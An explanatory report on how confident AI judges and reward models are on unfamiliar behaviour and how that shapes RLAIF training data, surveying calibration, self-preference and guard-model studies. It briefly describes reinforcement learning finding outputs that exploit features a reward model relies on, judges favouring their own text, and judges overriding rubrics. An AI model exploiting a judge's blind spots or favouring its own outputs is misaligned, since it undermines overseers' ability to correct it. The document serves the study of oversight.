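# AI judges' confidence on familiar and unfamiliar behaviour, and its effect on training data

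## What AI-labelled training data is, and what the asymmetry would be

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns which responses are wanted. This requires judgements, such as which of two answers is better or what score out of ten an answer deserves. People made these judgements at first, but now another language model, called an AI judge, often does. Data labelled this way is AI-labelled training data. The best-known way to use it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022).

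An AI judge's standards for good and bad behaviour come from its training data, but the models it grades keep changing. It may therefore grade familiar behaviour confidently and unfamiliar behaviour with little confidence. If so, this asymmetry could make training correct old failures strongly but new ones hardly at all.

### One comparison, from prompt to update

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline. In one example, an off-the-shelf model judges two candidate summaries of a Reddit post. Its prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the post and both summaries, and finally the words "Preferred Response=". In one version, the judge first writes out its reasons. The program then reads the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one.

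Judges tend to favour either the first or the second position, regardless of which summary is there. Lee and colleagues therefore ask twice, with the summaries swapped, and average the results. If the average is 60% for summary A and 40% for summary B, that pair of numbers is a soft label, which keeps the judge's probabilities. A hard label would round them to 1 and 0. This soft label is also close to a hedged label, which is near 50% and expresses almost no preference. But the judge may not have been unsure, because one that gives summary A 95% in one order and 25% in the other also averages 60%, despite clearly preferring a different summary each time.

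The next step is to train a reward model, a second and usually smaller network that learns to give any single response a numerical score. Training pushes the two summaries' scores towards values that reproduce the 60/40 split, which are close together, whereas a 95/5 label would push them far apart. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model replaces the judge in scoring responses.

In the last step, the model in training, called the policy, writes new summaries. The reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The judge does not evaluate these new summaries. The judge and the reward model may therefore each, at separate stages, have to evaluate responses unlike any they were trained on. As the policy changes, the reward model's training examples become less similar to the outputs it must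 score.

The method works well on ordinary tasks. Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures measure average quality, so they don't show how the method handles rare or new kinds of fault.

A variant drops the reward model. During training, the judge rates one response at a time from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. A judge that puts 90% on a score of 2 and 10% on a score of 3 produces a reward of 2.1. If it spreads its probability evenly over all ten scores, the reward is 5.5. Low confidence produces a middling reward, so a bad response that the judge is unsure about can get a higher reward than a bad response that it recognises.

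### How common AI feedback is

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLAIF a default method in the post-training literature. Price explains much of that. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong AI model under a cent. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that in a demonstration of training on a judge's scores, the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

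Several recent models have been trained with AI judges at scale. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, partly on human preference data, to train a large language model as the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same kind of judge comparing every pair of responses to a prompt. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that a judge at the shopping company Shopee compares an output with a reference answer where one exists, and gives a reward of 1 if the output is at least as good and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks without a checkable answer, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the model being trained, which grades its own outputs using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Because the grader has the same weights as the model it grades, it quite possibly has the same blind spots.

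Laboratories disclose their use of AI feedback unevenly. In February 2026, Anthropic named both human and AI feedback among the training methods for Claude Opus 4.6. The training section of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the values in the company's constitution for Claude but does not name AI feedback. Public documents therefore show only the minimum extent of the practice. Lambert expects large operations to keep using human labels, and describes human data as noisy with little bias and AI preference data as clean with a lot of bias. In clean but biased data, a gap in the judge's experience would affect many labels in the same way.

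### Four meanings of "unfamiliar"

Researchers who study familiarity measure different things. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges' preference for models from their own family, lists separate lines of work that link judging errors to perplexity, familiarity and likelihood. Four measures of familiarity are common.

Perplexity is the most mechanical measure. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means the model could easily have produced the text.

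Another measure is the judge's own ability to answer the question. A judge that cannot solve a problem has a poor basis for grading solutions to it, however ordinary the wording. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) builds a baseline from this idea by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. The comparison matters because a judge's uncertainty on hard questions can be mistaken for a preference for its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that evaluator uncertainty accounts for roughly 90% of what earlier tests had counted as this preference.

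Statistical distance is how far an output lies from the examples that the judge or reward model trained on. Researchers can measure it by representing texts as vectors. More crudely, they treat any benchmark absent from the training set as "out of distribution".

The last measure, coverage by the rubric, depends more on the judge's instructions than on the model. By this measure, a fault is unfamiliar if no criterion describes it, even if descriptions of such faults were common in the judge's training data.

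A single response can be familiar by some of these measures and unfamiliar by others. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and the judge that graded its conversations. In one case, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before confirming. A hypothetical reply that simply confirmed a latte would probably be familiar by the first three measures, because the text is predictable, any capable judge can say what a dairy allergy implies, and cafe orders are not unusual training material. It would be unfamiliar by the fourth, because the rubric had headings only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and none for safety. A finding about "unfamiliar behaviour" under one measure may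 therefore not apply under another. The most important case here is a new type of failure, meaning bad behaviour that the judge's training data, examples and rubric all leave out.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is how sure a judge is of a verdict. Researchers measure it from token probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, from a number the judge states, from the margin between two scores, or from the share of votes when the same judge grades the same pair several times. These measures are not interchangeable. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with majority votes on human preference data. Votes were the better guide for a judge built on Qwen 32B, while stated confidence was better for one built on Llama 70B. They also point out that methods designed for the probabilities of a single output token do not apply to judges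 that write out long reasoning first, as many current judges do.

"Better guide" here means better calibrated. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the verdicts it holds with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all verdicts. With 100 invented verdicts and two bins:

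| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80% | 20 | 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 80 | 95% | 72 | 90% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, which is respectable. The eight mistakes in the upper bin are confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with high confidence. The calibration error is the same whether they are scattered across many kinds of behaviour or concentrated in one. If they are scattered, the judge is a little overconfident. But if all eight concern one new failure type, and the judge saw that type only eight times, then it is 95% confident and 0% accurate on the behaviour that needs correcting.

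Poor calibration is also harder to detect on easy test sets. Radharapu and colleagues measured an error of 0.145 in the Llama 70B judge's stated confidence on JudgeBench, a hard benchmark, and 0.045 on RewardBench, an easier one. They attribute low errors like the second to high accuracy, since a judge that is always very sure looks calibrated when it is nearly always right.

### The conjecture as a chain

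With these terms the worry about under-corrected failures becomes four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. A judge's confidence falls as behaviour becomes unfamiliar.
2. Low confidence weakens the label, moving it towards 50% or towards a middling score.
3. A weak label weakens the corrective signal, the push that training data gives a model away from a bad behaviour.
4. The uncorrected behaviour persists, or spreads when later models learn from outputs that contain it.

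Published experiments test single links in the chain, but none tests the whole chain. Each link could fail on its own. The first fails if judges remain confident on unfamiliar behaviour. The second depends on how the judge's output is converted into a reward. Shopee's 1-or-0 reward is the same whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure, so the judge's uncertainty never reaches the policy. At the third link, a reward model that has learned a general rule from familiar cases may apply it to the new one despite a few uncertain labels. The fourth holds only if nothing else in training, including human feedback, removes the behaviour. Semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on labels it assigned itself (pseudo-labels), offers older evidence on the later links, though mostly from image classification.

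### Hedging, confident error and the unrecorded problem

In this chain, the judge reacts to a new type of failure by hedging. Its probability is near 50%, so the label carries little information and training corrects the failure too little. Hedging is the easiest of the possible reactions to deal with, because the low confidence shows which cases need another look. A developer can send those cases to a stronger judge or to a person, provided the confidence figures have been kept.

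A confident error is worse for training because the judge rates a bad response as good, and the label pushes the model towards the failure at full strength. Filtering out low-confidence labels does not remove these errors, and giving more weight to confident labels amplifies them. Fixing them requires information the judge lacks, which could come from human audits of its confident verdicts, new training examples, or a check that does not depend on the judge.

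The ordering agent's judge could add a free-text note about any suspected bug, and it wrote 125 of them over 220 conversations. By a keyword count, 114 described faults in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge had, in effect, found the problem, but the rubric had no heading for it, and 113 of the 114 notes were recorded under brand voice. None caused a conversation to fail the automatic quality check, because the developers had never connected that check to the judge's grades. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure of routing rather than perception.

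The study concerns quality control, and nobody trained a model on its grades, so it bears only on the second link, the step from what a judge detects to what its label records. But a model trained on such grades would presumably be penalised for its tone when its fault was charging a customer for the wrong order. A more confident judge would not help with this, but a new heading in the rubric and a connection from the grade to whatever acts on it might.

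Judges don't always follow a rubric, even when given one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which judges overlooked a requirement stated explicitly in the rubric or added one of their own. In one case, the judge overrode the rubric by applying the common norm of replying in the user's language, and rewarded an answer for being in English because the user had written in English.

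## How a judge's confidence changes as behaviour becomes unfamiliar

The argument's first claim is that a judge's confidence falls as behaviour becomes unfamiliar. Research on neural networks in general gives two opposite predictions. One is that a network gives wrong answers with high confidence when inputs are far from its training data, in which case a judge would make confident errors on new failures. The other is that the network falls back to a constant guess that hardly depends on the input, in which case a judge would hedge, provided that guess was close to 50%.

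### Confident extrapolation or a constant guess

The best-known argument for the first expectation is a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region each class's score changes linearly. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by an ever-larger factor, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the scores of different classes change at different rates, so the gap between the top two grows without limit.

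A classifier's last step turns the gaps between class scores into probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 60%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves ever further from the training data in almost any direction, as long as no two classes' scores have identical slopes. Rescaling the scores by a fixed factor does not prevent this.

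The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, and text fits the theorem even less well, because a judge reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a response cannot be multiplied by a number. The same researchers found a milder effect on ordinary images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs from the set, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, but it stayed far above the 10% or so that a network should have when it has no basis for choosing among ten classes. When the researchers adjusted the noise to maximise confidence, it reached 100%.

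The second expectation comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would do best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the share of each label in the training data, and with squared error it is the average label. A judge would therefore drift towards 50% if the better response came first in half of its training pairs, and a model trained to predict scores out of ten would drift towards the average score.

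To test this, Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity as the statistical distance between the test data and the training data. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. Its score is 0.5 when they are indistinguishable and 1 when it can always separate them. Predictions moved closer to the constant as this score rose, across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The unfamiliar data included corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from patients in other countries, and blurred faces.

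Only one of the eight datasets is text. It consists of Amazon reviews by users who were not in the training set, and the researchers kept only the reviews that the model misclassified, to strengthen the shift from the training data. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, whether or not the input is familiar, so this result is weaker evidence about text than the image results are about images.

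Each layer of a network multiplies the representation it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed number, the bias. Under the proposed mechanism, training inputs produce representations that lie along the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. Unfamiliar inputs line up with these directions less well, so the product shrinks, and it shrinks further at each later layer until the output comes mostly from the biases. When the researchers calculated what the last layers would produce from a representation of zero, the result was close to the optimal constant. Smaller outputs alone could explain a classifier's lower confidence, but not why models that predict an average and a variance predicted a higher variance on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution requires.

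There were exceptions. Handwritten digits that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier moved its predictions away from the constant, and their internal representations grew. In a model that estimates age, the representations of faces covered in random speckles also grew. The model judged these faces to be older, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This second exception seems more relevant to AI judges, because an input can be strange overall and still strongly display a feature that the network relies on, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well, so it may be more likely to find inputs like these than the equivalent of blur.

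*Exactness at Inference*, a 2026 paper on how networks extrapolate, treats the two results as correct under different conditions. It points out that many networks contain normalisation layers, which limit how large internal values can become. When an input has many dimensions and is far from the training data, the output may then depend on little except the biases, making it nearly constant. The paper calls this constant guess the more dangerous result in one respect, because a plausible middling value is less suspicious than an obviously absurd one. A reward of 5.5 out of ten, for example, would go unnoticed.

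### Where a reward model's default comes from

Unlike the networks in those experiments, reward models start from a pretrained language model, which already has broad knowledge. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this knowledge changes which constant the model falls back to. The constant becomes the best single guess for only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data.

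Their explanation is that, on a familiar example, fine-tuning can use knowledge the pretrained model already has to connect the question to the right output. On an unfamiliar example, the model lacks that knowledge, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what outputs to such questions are usually like. When it later meets another question beyond its knowledge, it produces a typical output as a blind guess.

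Here, a question is unfamiliar to the extent that the pretrained model can't answer it. The researchers measured this for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on two sets of questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they gave the model a few worked examples and treated a question as more unfamiliar the less probability the model assigned to the right answer. On TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long, they sampled 12 answers for each question and counted the wrong ones.

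The first tests of this idea used models that answer questions. One model was trained on MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, and another on a set in which the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as their answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C. On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that answer more often as questions became harder. A control model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, gave that answer at the same rate on easy and hard questions.

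Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. When the reward was +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention, models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3. When abstaining earned 0 instead, the models abstained on these questions.

The most relevant test here was on reward models. Each model received a question with an answer and learned to predict 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was false. Half of the familiar answers were correct in both training sets, but the unfamiliar answers were all correct in the first set and all false in the second. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set drifted towards 1 and those of the other model towards 0, whether or not the answer was correct. The first model therefore gave scores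 near 1 to false answers that it could not check.

How a reward model scores unfamiliar behaviour depends on the labels on its unfamiliar training examples. If those labels were mixed, the model hedges, but if they were nearly all favourable, it gives high scores by default, even to a new kind of failure. The effect of this default also depends on which responses are compared. When two responses are equally unfamiliar, a shared default score would cancel out and leave a margin near zero, which amounts to a hedged label. In reinforcement learning, an unfamiliar response competes with familiar ones, so a high default score could make it win.

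### Overestimated rewards and a conservative reward model

Kang and colleagues then showed that the default affects the finished model. They trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of film and book plots, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. FActScore, an automated fact-checker, was too slow to score every output during reinforcement learning, so they used it to label the data for training reward models instead.

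The standard reward model was built on Llama 2 but trained on responses written by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model. Many of those responses contained true facts that Llama 2 did not know, so the reward model could not verify them and learned that unfamiliar claims usually deserve a high score. On new text, it badly overestimated rewards as topics became more obscure.

For what they call a conservative reward model, the researchers changed only the source of the training responses. These now came from Llama 2 itself, on the same prompts. Where Llama 2 lacks knowledge, most of what it writes is false, so the unfamiliar examples carried low labels and the reward model's default became a low score. It did not overestimate on obscure topics. The share of true facts in the final models' outputs was:

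| Task | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reinforcement learning models produced about the same number of true facts, but the conservatively trained one did better because it left out false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model that had only been fine-tuned invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy, while the conservatively trained model wrote a single sentence about short films featuring puppets.

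This experiment traces the effect of unfamiliarity on the reward and then on the trained model's behaviour, so it covers more of the chain than most. However, it found that the reward was too high, whereas the conjecture predicts one that is too weak. It also used only one small model, and the bad behaviour it studied was inventing facts, which is hardly a new type of failure. A low default would also mark down good behaviour that happens to be unfamiliar. There was little sign of this problem in these tasks, where leaving out a doubtful fact is usually right.

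The standard reward model's situation may be common, because reward models in RLAIF are usually smaller than the judges that label their training data. If the judge approves of responses for qualities the smaller model cannot recognise, the smaller model may learn to give high scores to responses it cannot assess.

### Mild shifts and extreme ones

Both general expectations concern inputs far from the training data, but most failures that matter in practice occur on inputs much closer to it. The most direct evidence on these closer inputs comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a reward model on pairs of summaries for which people had already picked the better one. They measured its confidence as the probability implied by the difference between its two scores. To create unfamiliar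 inputs, they translated the posts being summarised, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish.

The last column of the table is the accuracy plus the calibration error. If all the error is overconfidence, this sum equals the average confidence. Otherwise it is an upper limit on the average confidence.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
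| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

When only the responses were translated, accuracy fell by almost seven points while confidence, on this reading, fell by about one. When only the prompts were translated, accuracy barely changed and calibration improved, but confidence dropped somewhat, by more than it did when only the responses were translated.

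A text is either translated or not, so LeVine and colleagues also tested a shift that they could vary by degree. They inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and gradually raised the probability of a change. At 25%, part of one sentence read "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". With mild changes to the responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, which made the reward model overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell quickly and caught up with the drop in accuracy, and calibration was better than on the original English text.

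That last result is less reassuring than it sounds. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in models that answer questions, notes that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every item. A reward model that is 50% sure of everything and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two responses.

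The shape of this curve is a problem for detecting failures that look almost normal. A fabricated reference in a good essay changes only a few words, and the coffee agent that confirms a latte after hearing about a dairy allergy produces an ordinary sentence. Measured by statistical distance, failures like these are mild shifts at most, and under mild shifts accuracy fell but confidence did not. The hedging that the conjecture predicts would appear mainly on gibberish, which few people would mistake for good work.

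The older image experiments show the same pattern. Hein and colleagues tried to correct their classifier's overconfidence by training it to give low confidence on noise. This lowered its confidence on very unfamiliar images but not on slightly unfamiliar ones. Confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to the training images but showing other kinds of object.

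It is unclear how far LeVine's curve applies to current judges, because it comes from one task and one reward model, built on DeBERTa, which is small by today's standards. LeVine and colleagues state that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift, and that when many words are changed, the human verdict on which summary is better may no longer hold. Their translation results resembled those with about 15% of words changed, perhaps because DeBERTa's pretraining data included several languages, making the translations less unfamiliar to the model than they look.

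The reward model's accuracy and confidence also dropped less than expected when the original post was a string of random words, which suggests that it graded the summaries partly without reference to the post. A current judge that writes out its reasons would probably detect that the post was nonsense.

Low confidence was a poor sign that an input was unfamiliar. The energy score, which is based on the size of both rewards together, worked better, but only moderately. Given one pair with translated responses and one without, it picked out the translated pair 73% of the time. Later reward models that output an estimate of their own uncertainty are designed to improve on this.

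Newer reward models can be much better calibrated on average. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error under 3% for a reward model trained on real conversations between people and chatbots. Its developers used half of a benchmark to convert score margins into probabilities and the other half to test the result. Both halves contain the same kinds of material, so the test measures average calibration but not calibration on unfamiliar responses.

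### Safety judges

Guard models are AI judges fine-tuned to decide whether a user's request or a model's response is safe. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. They measured confidence using the probabilities each model assigned to the words for the two verdicts. On one set of user requests, three of the four models whose confidence they plotted gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average calibration error for any model was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on responses.

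The tests on jailbreaks come closer to the question. A jailbreak is a request reworded to get round a model's safety training, often in very unnatural language, and Liu and colleagues treat it as a large shift from normal requests. On these requests WildGuard, one of the strongest models, had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) and a calibration error of 34.9%. They describe this only as poor calibration, but its direction can be inferred from the two figures. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can explain at most about 13 of the 34.9 points. If both figures describe the same verdicts, the rest must be underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard usually recognised the attack but was much less confident than its accuracy justified.

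This is the clearest case here of a judge being less confident on unfamiliar input, though its verdicts were mostly right. Training on its probabilities as soft labels would discourage jailbreaks less strongly than its accuracy justified, a loss that hard labels would avoid.

Other guard models did the opposite. On plainly worded harmful requests from the same benchmark, calibration error was 6.3% for WildGuard and 68.1% for Llama-Guard, an earlier model from Meta. A model choosing between two verdicts is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so underconfidence alone can produce an error of at most 50%, and Llama-Guard must have been confidently wrong about many of these requests.

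Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. A guard model built on Mistral had a calibration error of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. Familiarity could explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how far either model's responses were from the guard model's training data. Their jailbreak tests compare only two conditions, so they do not show how calibration changes as behaviour becomes gradually less familiar.

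### Prompted judges

Many current judges are general-purpose models that grade according to a prompt, with no special training for the task. Most recent calibration studies examine these judges, and most measure their average overconfidence.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs, each with one correct response and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o was overconfident whichever way its confidence was measured, with a calibration error of 39% by stated confidence, 47% by repeated votes and 45% by token probabilities. The table gives results for stated confidence, using the same calculation as before.

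| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 94.5% |

Accuracy ranges from 20% to 77% across the 14 judges, but implied confidence is between 84% and 95% for 12 of them, so inaccurate judges were about as confident as accurate ones. Several judges scored below 50%, even though guessing between two responses should be right half the time. The scoring probably also counted something other than wrong choices as errors, such as replies without a clear verdict, which would inflate the calibration error.

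The pairs in JudgeBench are hard, but not necessarily unfamiliar. Difficulty and unfamiliarity overlap if familiarity is measured by the judge's own ability to answer, as Kang and colleagues did in 2024. But Tian and colleagues did not sort the pairs by how well each judge could solve them. The flat column compares different judges on the same pairs, and showing how one judge's confidence changes with familiarity would require pairs of different familiarity.

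Studies of models answering questions come closer to measuring how confidence changes with familiarity. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, using each language's popularity as the measure of familiarity. It reports more overconfidence in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python or JavaScript. This would happen if confidence stayed the same across languages, since overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy and accuracy is lower in rare languages. However, one of the paper's correlations shows the opposite pattern. Stated confidence exceeded a second measure, based on which of two questions a model was surer about, by more in the languages where models did well. The study therefore suggests that confidence stays the same as languages become less familiar, but doesn't establish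 it.

Training can also change how a model's confidence varies with familiarity. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that earlier methods of training models to state calibrated confidence tend to leave their stated confidence clustered at the high end on tasks they have not seen. Its own method produced more low and middling confidence on those tasks. Finlay and colleagues also reduced calibration error on unseen question sets by training a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Nobody has yet shown that such training has the same effect on AI judges.

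A judge's internal activations can carry information about its errors even when its stated confidence stays flat. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes on several judges. These are simple formulas that use a judge's activations at the last token to predict whether its verdict is correct. On JudgeBench, which the probes had not seen in training, the probe for the Llama 70B judge had a calibration error of 0.077, about half that of the judge's stated confidence. For Qwen 32B, the error was 0.107 for stated confidence and 0.059 for the probe.

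On the easier RewardBench, the probes were too cautious and did worse, with Qwen's error rising from 0.027 to 0.106. A probe can detect doubt that the judge does not state, but it also indicates doubt where there should be little. These tests applied the probe to a different benchmark but did not measure how unfamiliar each pair was to the judge.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked whether developers can correct a judge's confidence on one kind of task and rely on the correction elsewhere. In eight domains, from school mathematics to chat summaries, thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab graded these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a judge that always said 50% would score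 0.25. Eight small judges averaged 0.414 and four somewhat larger ones averaged 0.299, so both groups would have done better on average by always saying 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232.

Corrections fitted in one domain often failed in another. Platt scaling, a common method that adjusts a judge's probabilities using two fitted numbers, made the small judges' probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. Fitting a simpler correction to only 16 labelled examples from the new domain reduced this to 9%.

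Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled examples alone. Suppose a quarter of the new answers are correct in one possible world and three quarters are correct in another, while the texts and the judge's scores are identical in both. Any method must give the same probability in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in at least one of them. The argument also applies to new failure types. Until somebody labels a few examples, a judge's confidence about them cannot be trusted, because it could be too high or too low.

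The domains in this study were different enough that a simple classifier could nearly always tell their questions apart, but it is unknown how far they were from what the judges had learned. The mathematics questions, for example, come from GSM8K, which is so widely used that most of the judges had probably seen similar material. The study therefore measures how unfamiliar a domain is to the correction, which may be quite different from how unfamiliar it is to the judge. Its individual results are also noisy because each domain had only 40 items.

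### The shape of the curve for each kind of judge

For reward models, the evidence supports a pattern in which confidence stays high when behaviour is mildly unfamiliar, then moves towards a default as it becomes more so. The default depends on how people or judges labelled the unfamiliar examples in training. It can be a hedge, a low score or, as in the biographies experiment, a high one. The evidence that confidence stays high at first comes from one small model from 2023, and the evidence for the default comes from experiments with another small model, so the overall pattern is better supported than any specific number.

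There are only two results for guard models, too few to show how confidence changes as behaviour becomes less familiar. WildGuard became much less confident on jailbreaks but remained accurate, while Llama-Guard was confidently wrong on plainer requests. A developer would have to test the particular model they use.

Prompted judges appear to have a nearly flat curve, at least in the confidence they state. This curve is the least certain of the three, because none of the studies varied unfamiliarity for a fixed judge, and the newest judge in any of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A fairly simple experiment could test it by giving a single judge responses with known faults, sorted by one of the measures of unfamiliarity, and recording its accuracy and confidence at each step. The experiment should also record the judge's scores, since judges may favour text with low perplexity regardless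 of how confident they are.

The first link therefore only partly holds. On most of this evidence, accuracy falls before confidence does, so when a new failure resembles normal behaviour, the judge is more likely to give it a confident wrong label than a hedged one.

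## Whether judges score familiar text higher

A judge's score differs from its confidence, since a judge can be certain that a response is bad. Hedging moves labels towards the middle of the scale, whereas a bias against unfamiliar text can lower that text's labels even when the judge is certain of every score.

Hedging would leave a new kind of failure under-corrected, but a bias against the unfamiliar would penalise it, perhaps more than a familiar failure. Most of the evidence on whether judges score familiar text higher comes from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. This research is relevant because a model usually finds its own text highly predictable. It concerns the second link in the chain, how the judge's reaction affects the label.

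### Self-preference and perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference against human votes. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared replies from two models. Eight of those models then acted as judges, including on pairs that contained one of their own replies. The measure of bias was:

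Bias = P(judge picks its own reply, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other reply, given that people preferred that one)

A judge has zero bias if it agrees with people equally often when they prefer its own reply and when they prefer another model's. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its reply (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other model's (42.5%). Its bias of 0.52 was the largest of the eight judges. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also clearly favoured their own replies. The other five had biases near zero, three of them slightly negative.

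The disagreements were often about style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4's reply began with a disclaimer that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's reply just gave the list. The human voter chose the plain list, but GPT-4, as judge, chose its own reply.

The judges were not told in the prompt which reply was theirs, so Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cause of self-preference in the text. They calculated each judge's perplexity on both replies, sorted the pairs by the difference, and compared the judge's choices with the human votes at each level. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested afterwards. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own reply. All the open judges found their own replies more predictable on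 average, so the researchers concluded that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text.

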